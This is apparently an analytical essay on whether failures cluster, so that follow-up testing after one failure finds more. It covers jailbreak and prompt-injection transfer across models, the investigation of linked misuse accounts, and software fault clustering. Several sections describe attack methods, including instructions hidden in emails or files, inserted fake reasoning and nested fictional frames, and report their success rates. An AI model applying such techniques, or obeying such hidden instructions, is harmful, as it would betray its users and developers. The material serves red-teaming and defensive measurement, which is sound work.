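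A ring of follow-up tests based on a broad label can be almost useless. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed a public competition to hijack AI agents by hiding instructions in the emails, files or web pages the agents read. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply to the user gave no sign of it. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded.

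Dziemian and colleagues used AI models to help sort the attempts into 27 strategies. The most successful strategy, inserting fake reasoning for the agent to adopt, worked 4.3% of the time, only about 1.35 times the overall rate. Attacks on agents that used software tools worked 4.8% of the time across all strategies. Targeting those agents would therefore have produced slightly more successes per attempt than using the best strategy on all agents.

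Some much narrower groups also covered a wide range of tasks. The largest group of nearly identical texts in the competition contained 63 successful attacks across 21 scenarios and nine models. One participant wrote all 63, and blocking their shared template might stop them all, so they may be a single distinct failure.

Dziemian and colleagues formed these groups from successful attacks only, so the groups can't be used to calculate a ring rate. An earlier competition provides a ring rate for a similar template. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that the template caused policy violations in 45% to 58% of the tested behaviours on three Gemini models, and in 33% on two models from other companies. The organisers chose this template as an example of an attack that works widely, so a typical reported jailbreak would probably transfer less well.

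### Grouping by wording or by mechanism

Testers could also define a family by the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it reads a prompt. Ball and colleagues compared Vicuna's activations for each harmful request with and without a jailbreak. The differences formed clusters that matched the types of jailbreak, and the broader groups were much like those a person would make from the wording. For example, fictional frames were close to prompts that ask the model to play an evil character. If the chatbot in the opening example resembled Vicuna, the company could follow up the report about a novel by testing evil-character prompts too.

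Ball and colleagues then tested whether different types of jailbreak share a mechanism. They averaged the differences for one type and subtracted the result from the model's activations while it answered jailbreaks of another type. They tested each pair of types on 20 jailbreaks that had worked before. In about 90% of the pairs among the 12 most effective types, at most one of the 20 still worked, even where the two types had little wording in common. When they subtracted a random change of the same size, between 40% and 100% still worked.

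If one change to the model blocks many kinds of jailbreak, they might all count as one distinct failure under the one-repair rule. The change could also have made the model refuse more in general, but the model still answered harmless questions.

The later experiment by Kirch and colleagues suggests that jailbreaks have less in common. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from a model's activations whether a jailbreak would succeed. When the training data included every attack method, the probes were right at least 70% of the time, and more than 80% of the time for three of the five models. Guessing would have been right half the time.

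Kirch and colleagues then trained probes on the ten most successful methods, leaving out one at a time. On the omitted method, average accuracy was mostly below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. A tester who used such a probe to choose prompts could easily find fewer failures than by choosing at random.

The two results don't strictly conflict, since one change might stop several kinds of jailbreak even if different signs predict their success. The exception in the later experiment, Ministral 8B, suggests another explanation. Probes transferred consistently better on this model, which Kirch and colleagues describe as having no safety fine-tuning. A model with little safety training might fail in one general way, while safety training might leave several separate gaps. Vicuna, which is easy to jailbreak, would then resemble Ministral. This is a guess based on a handful of small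 models.

A developer's safest first step is to try the reported technique on other requests. This needs no access to the model's activations, and the success rates above suggest that it usually finds more failures. A developer with that access could also test prompts that look different but change the activations in a similar way. Failures from those prompts are best counted separately, because nobody seems to have compared the two approaches at equal budget.

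The rule for choosing prompts also needs to be tested on a technique that wasn't used to design it. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) does this for detectors by putting every example of one jailbreak type in the test set. If a developer tests the rule only on more examples of the technique it was designed from, the rule will look more general than it is.

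### From one model to another

Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the competition's successful attacks on 15 models. The success rate ranged from 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 53% on Qwen3 VL 235B. Only 0.5% of attempts on Opus 4.5 in the competition succeeded, so the enrichment ratio for that model appears to be 5.

But the collection included 44 attacks that had already beaten Opus 4.5, and a ring rate should leave out index failures like these. A 2.5% success rate means about 67 attacks succeeded. At least half of the 44 worked again, so 22 to 44 of the successes were repeats. That leaves 23 to 45 successes among the 2,635 attacks from other models, which gives a rate of 0.9% to 1.7% and a ratio of about 1.7 to 3.4.

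Even this may be too high, because participants submitted only about a quarter of their attempts for judging, and the competition's success rate counts the rest as failures. If some of the unsubmitted attempts would have passed, the background rate was higher than 0.5%.

Success rates also depended on which model an attack had already beaten. The attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the competition, worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) reports a similar pattern for agents that browse the web. Attacks that succeeded on GPT-5 also succeeded on other models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for attacks that succeeded on DeepSeek-R1.

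Part of this asymmetry is arithmetic, since a transfer rate may be high only because the second model fails often. Suppose 1,000 attacks include 20 that work on a strong model, 400 that work on a weak one, and 16 that work on both. Then 80% of the attacks that work on the strong model also work on the weak one, but only 4% of those that work on the weak model also work on the strong one. The background rates are 40% for the weak model and 2% for the strong one, so the enrichment ratio is 2 in both directions.

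In the competition, attacks from the strongest model were better than average even after allowing for this. Attacks from Opus 4.5 worked on every other model at least 44% of the time. For Gemini 3 Pro, that is at least 2.75 times the 16% success rate of the whole collection. However, participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for another, which may have made attacks transfer more often.

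An experiment with a fixed set of prompts avoids that problem. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts. They collected ten replies to each prompt from each of 20 open models, about two million in all. A judge scored every reply from 0 to 1 for how far it fulfilled the harmful request.

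Angell and colleagues defined a jailbreak's strength as its average score over the ten replies. They counted it as a success on another model if at least one of its ten replies there scored 0.5 or higher, which is a generous standard.

The researchers measured how similar two models are using 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found the 100 others with the closest activations in each model, then calculated how much the two sets overlapped. They compared all 380 ordered pairs of models. A jailbreak's strength on one model was always a good guide to its success on the other when the two were highly similar, but only sometimes when they were less similar. The relationship was clearer for models with at least 14 billion parameters.

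They also made some models more alike by training one model on another's replies to 52,000 harmless prompts. In one pair, the similarity score rose from 0.28 to 0.42. After this training, jailbreaks that were strong on the retrained model worked better on the other model in all three pairs they tried. The other model and the jailbreaks had not changed, so the retrained model now better predicted which jailbreaks would work on the other model.

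A developer can use this result to decide which models to test first with a reported jailbreak. The strongest candidates are its own models whose activations are similar to those of the model that failed. The per-prompt failure rates from Chang and colleagues suggest that these will often be models built on the same base model. The developer can't measure similarity this way for other companies' closed models, so it has to try the prompt on them.

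Angell and colleagues found that weaker judges often counted a reply as a successful jailbreak just because the model hadn't refused, even when the reply contained nothing harmful. Such judges make jailbreaks seem to transfer more often than they do.

### When several vendors share a jailbreak

The cases involving Irregular showed that companies can share a failure through a common supplier, but a jailbreak can affect several companies even if they have no supplier in common. The CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (April 2025) described two jailbreaks that worked on many services with almost the same wording. The first used one fictional scenario inside another and affected eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The second affected seven of the eight.

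The notice shows that one finding can be a good reason to test elsewhere, but it doesn't give a transfer rate. It lists the affected services but omits how many others blocked the prompts and how often each prompt worked. The eight services were not fully independent, since Microsoft's Copilot used OpenAI's models.

The CERT Coordination Center's notice also doesn't show whether any vendor tested variants or just blocked the reported prompts. The center notified five companies on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, then published the notice on 25 April. According to the notice, various vendors had provided statements and changed their services. But its entries for individual vendors contain a statement only from DeepSeek, which called the report a traditional jailbreak and promised further improvements.

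Such a report may often not reach the other vendors. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026), Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the reward programmes that OpenAI and Anthropic run for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants must sign confidentiality agreements that don't clearly allow them to tell a second company about a jailbreak that also works on its models. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting vulnerabilities.

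Anthropic's newer channel for jailbreaks that target the cyber safeguards of Claude Fable 5 is more open. Anyone can report a jailbreak without a confidentiality agreement and also send it to other affected vendors. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want similar channels for other kinds of harm, and they want existing confidentiality agreements to allow reports to other companies. They also propose an independent clearinghouse that would notify all affected developers at once and give them time to fix the problem before publication. Both have a professional interest in better reporting channels, since Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks and Gleave heads FAR.AI, which tests models for developers.

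Under such a system, a report about one company's model could become an index failure for every other company. Each could send the reported prompt to its own models many times, then try the technique on other requests, much as software developers look for variants of a reported vulnerability. Knowing which model was jailbroken would help them, because an attack that succeeds against a robust model is more likely to work on others.

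The clearinghouse would publish how often jailbreaks occur, how severe they are and how long repairs take. If developers also reported how many tests they had run, including tests of randomly chosen prompts, the same records would show how much knowing about one company's jailbreak helps another company find its own failures. FLARE-AI, a tool released in July 2026 by researchers from several American universities, already provides part of the reporting route. It sends reports directly to the CERT Coordination Center, though developers can still choose not to respond.

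## Misuse reports and the accounts connected to them

A misuse report identifies an account that someone used for prohibited work, such as hacking or fraud. That account is the index failure, and the ring is the set of accounts connected to it, which may include others run by the same person. Investigators search records of what these accounts have already done, as in Anthropic's transcript reviews, whereas a developer can follow up a jailbreak report by trying the prompt elsewhere. Published investigations show that one account can lead to many more, but not how often this happens or how much better it works than reviewing accounts at random.

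### How investigators connect accounts

Accounts may share an operator, a payment method, technical infrastructure such as a server, or a pattern of behaviour such as reused instructions. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and several of them show that the choice of connection affects which accounts an investigation finds. In an operation that monitored Chinese dissidents, shared infrastructure led Anthropic to a second group of accounts. In another, aligned with an Iranian opposition movement in exile, the accounts had no infrastructure in common, so a search based on infrastructure alone would have missed the network. Anthropic connected the accounts through a shared AI agent platform, a common playbook and the operators' jobs at the movement's media outlets.

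Some connections are weak evidence that operations are related. Two of the Chinese surveillance operations used the same exit point of a commercial VPN, but these services route many unrelated customers through shared addresses. The shared exit point therefore means little without other evidence, such as the similar work these operations did.

An account may also have more than one user. Anthropic found an account that a reseller was using to serve more than a dozen unrelated customers. One customer had spent about an hour on a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. In a different case, a hacktivist who attacked European political parties and media for a month used only stolen API keys, the credentials that let a customer's software use a model. The keys' owners were victims, so an investigator would have been wrong to hold them responsible.

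### What the investigations found

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had targeted about 30 organisations and broken into a handful. Many of the tasks it gave Claude looked legitimate on their own, but the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Anthropic spent the next ten days working out the extent of the campaign and banned accounts as it identified them.

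The investigation therefore seems to have found accounts beyond those first detected. But Anthropic doesn't say how many there were, what connected them, or how many other accounts its staff reviewed and cleared.

Investigating a blocked request can also uncover more misuse. In May 2026, an automated filter blocked a request for Claude's help with a grant application for work to alter the chikungunya virus. The filter appeared to have blocked every related exchange, but Anthropic investigated further because the work was planned at a military research institute. The investigation led to a platform that served dozens of life-science researchers in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. Anthropic banned all the associated accounts, but the operator regained access within days. Later activity showed that the chikungunya research had continued, with Claude providing editorial help.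 Anthropic doesn't say how many accounts were involved or how many of the platform's researchers were doing worrying work.

Other cases in the same publication vary in what they disclose:

| Operation | How the investigation began | Accounts | Main connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated news in Bangladesh | Internal investigation | 29 | One operator |
| Surveillance of Iranians by two linked units | Not stated | 16 | Both units fed the same central system |
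| Drone-swarm software in Russia | Internal investigation | 9 | One freelance team |
| Monitoring of Chinese dissidents | Not stated | Two groups of unstated size | Shared infrastructure |
| Iranian opposition in exile | Internal investigation | Not stated | Shared agent platform and playbook |
| Pro-Russian radio in the Central African Republic | Tip from outside investigators | 1 | None |
| Political posts in Kenya | Tip from OpenAI | 1 | None |

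Five of the nine influence operations that Anthropic describes involved a single account. Either those operators had no other accounts with Anthropic or the investigators didn't find the others. Operators may also have accounts with other companies. OpenAI's tip about Kenya concerned people who had returned to its own platform after earlier misuse.

### Whether misuse clusters among connected accounts

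Only the drone-swarm case in the table includes a count of connected accounts with no sign of the same misuse. The team had nine accounts, and eight were used only for ordinary freelance work. If the ninth is the index failure, the ring rate for weapons work is zero out of eight.

Eight accounts are too few to rule out clustering. If 31% of such accounts were involved in weapons work, a sample of eight would still contain none about one time in 20. Assuming a background rate of 1 in 10,000, the rate among such accounts could be anywhere from zero to about 3,000 times the background rate.

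One operator used all 29 accounts in Bangladesh to produce fabricated news, which seems to show the opposite, but investigators may have connected some of the accounts because they were used for the same thing. If accounts are included in the ring only because of misuse, the ring rate will be 100% whether or not misuse clusters. To measure clustering, investigators would need to select accounts by a rule that doesn't depend on misuse, such as "every account that paid with this card", and count all the accounts that meet it. Even then, the 29 accounts might count as only one distinct failure, because they all belonged to one operation.

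Anthropic came closer to such a rule when it reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable dual-use potential, meaning the results could help with either medicine or weapons. That share must have been below half, and dual-use research is not necessarily misuse. A fair comparison would need a similar review of biology research at other institutions, since a random sample of all users would include very little biology.

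None of these investigations included a random sample of accounts reviewed to the same standard, so their yields, however high, can't be turned into enrichment ratios. Health officials would have the same problem if they tested only the contacts of people known to have a disease.

### Which cases become public

Anthropic chose its published cases as examples of the "most notable and novel" activity it had found. Such selection can make follow-up look more productive than it is. Suppose investigators follow up 1,000 misuse reports and find further misuse in 50 cases. If they publish ten of those 50, every published follow-up will have found further misuse, although only 5% of all follow-ups did. Anthropic's selection is less extreme, since it includes operations with only one account, but Anthropic doesn't say how many follow-ups found nothing.

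Larger collections of cases can have the same problem. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigations had found the accounts. Guru and colleagues selected them from a larger set of banned accounts because they had enough detail to classify the techniques used. They don't say how many of the accounts were found through a connection to another account.

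The analysis also uses "accounts" and "actors" interchangeably, which matters if one person holds several accounts. If every person had four accounts and used them all the same way, the 832 accounts would provide only as much information as 208 independent ones, a design effect of 4.

Follow-up can make the share of risky accounts appear to grow. Guru and colleagues rated 33.5% of the accounts as medium risk or higher in the first half of the year and 56.1% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. Better tracing of connected accounts could have a similar effect. Suppose 33 of 100 banned accounts are risky, and investigators then find 50 more accounts belonging to the same risky operators. The share of risky accounts rises to 55%, although the number of operators hasn't changed.

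Public databases have a different bias because they depend mainly on news coverage. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, warn that the AI Incident Database under-represents minor events and over-represents high-profile ones. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, such databases also favour acute, dramatic events reported in English over slow or diffuse harm.

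A raw count of incidents depends on how much people use a system, how often that use causes harm, and how likely someone is to report the harm. The count could double because the system has become more dangerous, because twice as many people use it, or because journalists have become more interested.

A single incident record can also cover anything from one case to thousands. The same framework includes an AI-assisted search of the AI Incident Database for cases in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. The search found two matching records for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but the estimated number of harms rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Six of the 2025 records described individual people, three described safety tests, and three combined many cases and probably account for nearly all of the estimated harms. A follow-up programme that gave each record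 equal attention would treat one person's case and a record covering thousands as equally important.

California requires companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report collisions, which offers a rare chance to check a news-based database against mandatory reports. Abraham and colleagues compared the reports from July 2014 to February 2025 with the database's 75 incidents from the same period. They also tried to correct the incident counts for reporting delays, distance driven and media attention. They concluded that these statistical methods were not enough on their own to judge risk and should instead inform a panel of experts.

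Self-driving incidents were reported after an average delay of 170 days. If misuse reports took as long to appear, a developer who relied on news coverage would start looking for connected accounts almost six months late.

Developers who follow up only alerts from their own automated monitors still start from a selected set of incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* cites research on generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. If the failures people report differ from the ones monitors catch, a ring rate based on one group may not apply to the other.

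### The cost to users who did nothing wrong

The main objection to following up connected accounts is that it exposes people to scrutiny because of someone else's behaviour. A reviewer may read their private conversations or mistakenly close their accounts. Even when follow-up is very productive, most of the connected users are innocent. If 2% of 1,000 connected accounts are involved in misuse, reviewing them all also exposes 980 uninvolved accounts to scrutiny.

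Random review would expose more innocent people per case found than follow-up would. At a background rate of 1 in 10,000, investigators would have to review about 200,000 random accounts to find the same number of cases (20). But even with its higher yield, follow-up concentrates the burden on people who happen to share a network, employer or country with someone who broke the rules, instead of spreading it evenly as random review does.

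A link between accounts matters more when it leads to a ban. In the weapons-development cases, Anthropic banned every account it could link to the actors, presumably including the eight that did only ordinary freelance work. Those accounts belonged to the same team, which had also got around Anthropic's geographic restrictions, so there may have been good reason to ban them all. Banning every linked account would be much harder to defend if the accounts shared only an address.

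The biology cases show how difficult the judgement can be. Anthropic banned the accounts but does not claim that the scientists intended harm, and it withheld their names because identifying them could put them at risk. It concludes that safe access to advanced biological capabilities will require information about users' accounts and institutions. Relying on this information could help legitimate researchers prove who they are, but it could also exclude people at distrusted institutions, where Anthropic's own review found mostly ordinary science.

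A developer can limit the harm by stating which connections count before anyone reviews the accounts. For example, it could include accounts that share a payment card but exclude those that share only a commercial VPN. It could also limit how many steps the search goes from the original account. Otherwise each new account can add its own connections, until the search includes people who have nothing to do with the first report.

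Graded review can also reduce the intrusion. An automated check could look at limited data first, and a person would read conversations only if there were a further sign of misuse. A developer could then require evidence from an account's own activity before banning it. But misuse may be visible only across many tasks, as in the GTG-1002 campaign, so a first check that looked at each request separately could clear accounts that are involved in misuse. Keeping enough records to see the whole pattern would itself intrude on privacy, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* points out that large numbers of alerts also take a lot of staff time to check.

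Published error rates would help outsiders judge whether the burden is reasonable. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of misuse and wrongly flag 1% of innocent accounts. In the ring of 1,000, they would flag 18 accounts correctly and about ten wrongly, so more than a third of the flagged accounts would be innocent. In a random sample of 1,000, they would also flag about ten innocent accounts but would probably find no real misuse. The measured rates would be 2.8% in the ring and 1% in the random sample, so the enrichment ratio would appear to be about 2.8, although the true ratio is 200.

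Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake if they know which accounts are connected to a banned one. If suspicion led them to wrongly flag 5% of innocent connected accounts but only 1% of innocent random ones, they would measure a ratio of about 5 even if neither group contained any misuse. Hiding the connection from reviewers would remove this source of bias. Developers could also publish how many connected accounts they reviewed, cleared, banned and later restored on appeal. For the cases above, Anthropic gives at most the number of accounts it found or banned.

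## Software defects: whether bugs lie close together

Software testers have studied whether failures lie close together since at least 1980, mostly in programs that take numbers as input. Such a program normally gives the same output for the same input, so testers can map exactly which inputs make it fail. Their research shows that a single fault often makes many neighbouring inputs fail. Separate faults also tend to occur in the same parts of the code, which matters more to a tester looking for new problems.

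### Failure regions

A failure region is the set of inputs that fail because of one fault. Chen, Leung and Mak (2004), in *Adaptive Random Testing*, illustrate one with a program that takes two numbers, *x* and *y*, each between 0 and 10. The programmer wrote the condition *x* + *y* > 3 instead of *x* + *y* > 4, so the program fails when the sum is above 3 but no higher than 4. The failing inputs form a diagonal strip that covers 3.5% of a square plot of all possible inputs, so a random tester needs about 29 tests on average to find a failure.

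Suppose the tester finds that (1.75, 1.75) fails. Of the inputs within a distance of 1 from that point, 44% fail, which is an enrichment ratio of about 13. Within a distance of 0.35, every input fails, and the ratio rises to about 29. But changing one digit in the code fixes all of these failures, so the follow-up tests would find many failing inputs but no new distinct failure.

The strip is one of three common patterns. In a block pattern, the failing inputs form one or a few compact areas, such as the area where both numbers are between 4 and 5. In a point pattern, they are isolated spots all over the square, so the neighbours of a failing input almost always pass. With a strip, the direction of the next test also matters. A tester who starts at (1.75, 1.75) can raise one number and lower the other by the same amount and stay inside the strip all the way to the edge of the square, but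 raising both by 0.3 leaves it. Direction also mattered for Llama 3.3's failures in the trading scenario, which continued when the prompt got longer and nearly stopped when it got much shorter.

Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2009), in a review also called *Adaptive Random Testing*, collect the evidence that such regions exist, all of it from numerical programs. White and Cohen showed in 1980 that a wrong condition in a program often produces a connected region of failures. Ammann and Knight found connected regions in a small sample of programs in 1988. In 1993 Bishop examined control functions for nuclear reactors and found that almost every fault was what he called a "blob". Chan and colleagues, who named the three patterns, argued that strips and blocks are much more common than points.

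### Spreading tests away from inputs that passed

If failing inputs have failing neighbours, passing inputs will mostly have passing neighbours, and the tester will probably learn little from a test close to one that passed. Adaptive random testing, described in a 2004 paper by Chen, Leung and Mak, is based on this idea. The first test is random. For each later test, the tester generates ten random candidates, measures how far each is from the nearest test already run, and runs the one with the greatest distance. This continues until a test fails.

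Suppose tests at (2.2, 2.2) and (8, 8) have passed, and three of the candidates are (2.1, 2.1), (5, 5) and (9, 2). Their distances from the nearest earlier test are 0.14, 3.96 and 6.08, so the tester would run (9, 2), the farthest of the three.

The same premise favours testing close to an input that failed, but adaptive random testing looks for an index failure and stops there, before follow-up testing begins. Chen and colleagues stopped at the first failure because developers usually fix a fault before they resume testing. They also chose not to use the expected number of failures, a common measure at the time, because a higher number doesn't necessarily mean more distinct failures.

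In a comparison on 12 small numerical programs, adaptive random testing needed fewer tests than ordinary random testing to reach the first failure in every program. The programs contained deliberately inserted errors that made between 0.03% and 0.18% of inputs fail. The reduction was between 34% and 52% for nine programs, 11% for one, and under 2% for the other two, where it could have been due to chance. In the best case, the average fell from 1,431 tests to 686.

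*An upper bound on software testing effectiveness* (2008), by Chen and Merkel, shows that testers who know the size, shape and orientation of a failure region, but not its location, can on average save at most half of the tests that random testing needs. Suppose the region covers a thousandth of the input space. The best plan is a regular grid of 1,000 tests, spaced so that exactly one lands in the region. That test is equally likely to come at any point in the sequence, so the tester needs about 500 tests on average. Random testing needs 1,000 because it can repeat itself. The limit applies to the average, and the saving for an individual program can be slightly larger, as in the best case above.

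This limit applies only to a tester who doesn't know where the region is. An index failure shows where it is, which is why the enrichment ratio in the strip example could reach 13 or 29 instead of 2. But it shows only the location of a fault the tester already knows about. A tester looking for a different fault still has to search without a location, unless separate faults also lie close together.

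Testing near a failing input is still useful for understanding the fault. *Identification of Failure Regions for Programs with Numeric Inputs* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) describes a method for mapping a failure region from one failing input. The tester moves away from the input in a fixed direction until a test passes, then goes back half a step and keeps halving the step to close in on the boundary. In the example, a tester starting from (1.6, 1.6) with a first step of 1 in the *x* direction would test *x* = 2.6, which passes, then 2.1 and 2.35, which both fail. The true boundary is at 2.4. Repeating this in several directions outlines the region, which can help a programmer locate the fault. The basic method assumes a single failure region with no inward curves.

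### Whether the gains survive realistic conditions

In *Adaptive random testing*, Arcuri and Briand (2011) argued that the method's apparent success was an illusion. They pointed out that earlier research relied on simulations or on programs with unreasonably high failure rates. After running nearly ten trillion tests on 3,727 programs with artificial faults, they concluded that the method was highly inefficient.

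The main computing overhead is measuring distances. Every new test requires comparing ten candidates with all the earlier tests, so *n* tests need about 5*n*² comparisons. In the best case among the 12 programs, the method makes about 2.4 million comparisons to avoid 745 tests, or about 3,200 per test avoided. If one input in a million fails and the method halves the number of tests from a million to 500,000, it makes about 2.5 million comparisons per test avoided. A small numerical program can run many times in the time those comparisons take.

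Slower tests change this calculation. If a test takes a second, as a call to a language model might, and a comparison takes a microsecond, the comparisons take 2.5 seconds for each second of testing saved at a failure rate of one in a million. At one in 100,000, they take a quarter of a second, so the method is worth using. *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) similarly advises using the method only when generating a test takes considerably less time than setting it up and running it. *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing* proves that even the most effective systematic method becomes less efficient than random testing once its analysis takes more than a certain amount of time per test.

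The criticism about failure rates also seems fair. The survey covers 140 papers published up to the end of 2017, and only one of their simulations used a failure rate as low as one input in 100,000. More than 55 of the papers tested for artificial faults, and only 12 found real ones. Some evidence suggests that the method saves a larger share of tests when failures are rare, but the survey calls for more simulations at low rates to confirm this.

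Some researchers have responded to critics by trying to reduce the method's computing time. *Toward Cost-effective Adaptive Random Testing* (2023), for example, uses an approximate search for the nearest earlier test. Meyer (2011) instead objected to the critics' evidence in *Testing insights*. His group's tool, AutoTest, looks for real mistakes in software, and he distrusts any conclusion about testing that comes from artificial faults. This is a reasonable objection to Arcuri and Briand's experiment, but it applies equally to the 12 programs that first made the method look promising.

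None of this rules out clustering. Arcuri and Briand criticised a method of finding the first failure, and much of their criticism concerns the computing time needed to spread tests out. A tester who starts from a known failure needs to measure distances only from that input, which takes almost no time.

### Files that had faults before

In the strip example, follow-up tests repeatedly found the same fault. Research on where faults occur in code comes closer to measuring distinct failures, because it counts the faults programmers fixed instead of the inputs that failed.

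Kim, Zimmermann and colleagues (2007), in *Predicting Faults from Cached History*, started from the idea that faults come in bursts. Their method, BugCache, keeps a short list of suspicious files. When a developer fixes a fault, the file that contained it goes on the list, along with files that developers had changed at the same time. Recently added files go on too. Files near a known fault can therefore join the list without anyone having found a second fault.

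In seven open-source projects with more than 200,000 revisions, a list of 10% of the files accounted for 73% to 95% of the faults. On average, a listed file had 7.3 to 9.5 times as many faults as files overall, and 24 to 171 times as many as an unlisted file.

These ratios probably overstate how much work the list would save. Large files tend to contain more faults, but they also take longer to check. If the listed 10% of files held 40% of the code, they would have only 1.8 to 2.4 times as many faults per line as the code overall. Part of the gain may come from the recently added files, which are on the list whether or not they are close to a known fault. Developers who have just fixed a fault in a file may also examine the rest of it more carefully, which would make the faults they find cluster somewhat even if the actual faults were spread evenly.

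An earlier study at AT&T Labs found a similar concentration. According to Microsoft's *Paper Summary #2*, Ostrand, Weyuker and Bell reported in 2004 that 20% of the files had 80% of the bugs. A tester can use this figure only by knowing beforehand which 20% to check. BugCache is more relevant to follow-up testing because it uses earlier faults to choose what to check.

Separate faults can lie close together because some code is harder to write correctly, a programmer may repeat the same misunderstanding in several functions, and a hurried repair can introduce a new fault next to the old one. A file is a convenient unit for measuring closeness because a developer always knows which file a repair changed.

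### Variants of known security vulnerabilities

In security, searching for vulnerabilities similar to a known one is called variant analysis. An analyst first identifies the mistake behind the reported vulnerability, such as using the size stated in an image file without checking it. The analyst then looks for the same mistake elsewhere in the code and checks whether the fix blocks every way of reaching the original vulnerability.

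Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown vulnerabilities, tracks zero-days, which are vulnerabilities that attackers exploit before a fix is publicly available. *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* (Stone, 2021) found that 25% of the zero-days detected that year were closely related to vulnerabilities that were already public. In the first half of 2022, the share was at least nine out of 18 (Stone, 2022). Four of those nine were variants of zero-days that attackers had used in 2021, according to Dark Reading's *18 Zero-Days Exploited So Far in 2022* (2022).

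For the whole of 2022, Google's *The ups and downs of 0-days* reports that 17 of the 41 zero-days found being exploited (41%) were variants of previously reported vulnerabilities. Eight of the 41, about a fifth, were variants of earlier exploited zero-days, with seven from 2021 and one from 2020, according to TechTarget's *Google 41 zero day vulnerabilities exploited in 2022*.

The 2022 share may be the latest that Google has published. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, counted 90 zero-days in 2025, 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023, but did not say how many were variants. They also describe a case that looks like clustering. Attackers had exploited a flaw in an image-reading library on Samsung phones, and researchers found several other vulnerabilities in the same library within months. The library may have had unusually many flaws, or the attack may have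 led more people to examine it.

The Project Zero counts can't provide an enrichment ratio. They measure the share of exploited vulnerabilities that were close to an earlier one, whereas a ring rate would measure the share of searches near an earlier vulnerability that find another. The counts also depend on where attackers look. Beer (2022), also of Project Zero, attributes the high share of variants to attackers taking the path of least resistance. If attackers spent half their time near known vulnerabilities and found 17 there and 24 elsewhere, they would have done slightly worse near the known ones.

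The counts also mix neighbouring faults with incomplete repairs. Sometimes the same mistake exists in two places and the developer fixes only the reported one. The variant is then a neighbouring fault and is evidence that faults cluster. In other cases the repair blocks the reported attack but leaves the underlying mistake, so attackers can reach it by another route. That variant belongs to the original failure region, and a better repair would have removed it. Stone argued that more thorough investigation and patching could have prevented the quarter of 2020's zero-days that were related to earlier ones. This is a strong argument for follow-up testing, but it doesn't show how many of those zero-days were new faults rather than the result of incomplete repairs.

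A repair may also fail to reach every affected device. When Beer wrote about several vulnerabilities in the driver for a widely used graphics chip, the supplier had already fixed them, but phones from Google, Samsung, Xiaomi and Oppo did not yet have the fixes. Testing any unrepaired phone with that driver would have found the same failures. A ring of such phones could have a very high enrichment ratio, but it would contain only failures that the supplier already knows how to repair.

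### What carries over to language models

Of the findings about software bugs, those about shared causes apply best to AI. OpenAI's goblins and the breaches in Irregular's test environments each had shared causes. The evidence from files and variants suggests that a developer who knows the cause of a failure should look for that cause elsewhere, even where the resulting failures would look different. But developers often don't know the cause, and a model has no source code to search for a repeated mistake.

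The map of inputs doesn't carry over well to language models. In the two-number program, every input has a fixed position in a square, and a random test is equally likely to come from anywhere in it. Prompts have no fixed positions, so the developer has to choose how to measure the distance between them. The background rate also depends on whose traffic the developer samples and when. Chen and colleagues' 2009 review recommends a distance that predicts whether two inputs will have the same failure behaviour, and suggests similarity of computation as a guide. For language models, a possible equivalent is the similarity of activations that Ball and colleagues measured.

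Even in simple programs, inputs with similar wording may need different handling. Huang and colleagues give the example of a program that checks whether a text is a valid date. It should accept both "2019-01-31" and "1998-12-24", which look quite different, but reject "2019-01-3X", which differs from the first by only one character. Their survey also lists conditions that favour adaptive random testing, including inputs with few dimensions and failures that fall in a few compact regions. Nearly all the simulations it covers used two-dimensional inputs, and very few went beyond four dimensions, whereas a hundred-word prompt can vary in far more ways.

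The method is also much less efficient when outputs vary by chance. An input in the diagonal strip fails every time, so one test shows which side of the boundary it is on. With a prompt that fails only some of the time, the tester would need repeated samples at each step.

Software testers also have clearer ways to recognise a failure than testers of language models, who usually depend on a judge that makes mistakes. Chen and colleagues compared each faulty program's output with that of the original. Meyer's tool reports a fault when a run violates a contract, which is a condition in the code that a correct run must satisfy.

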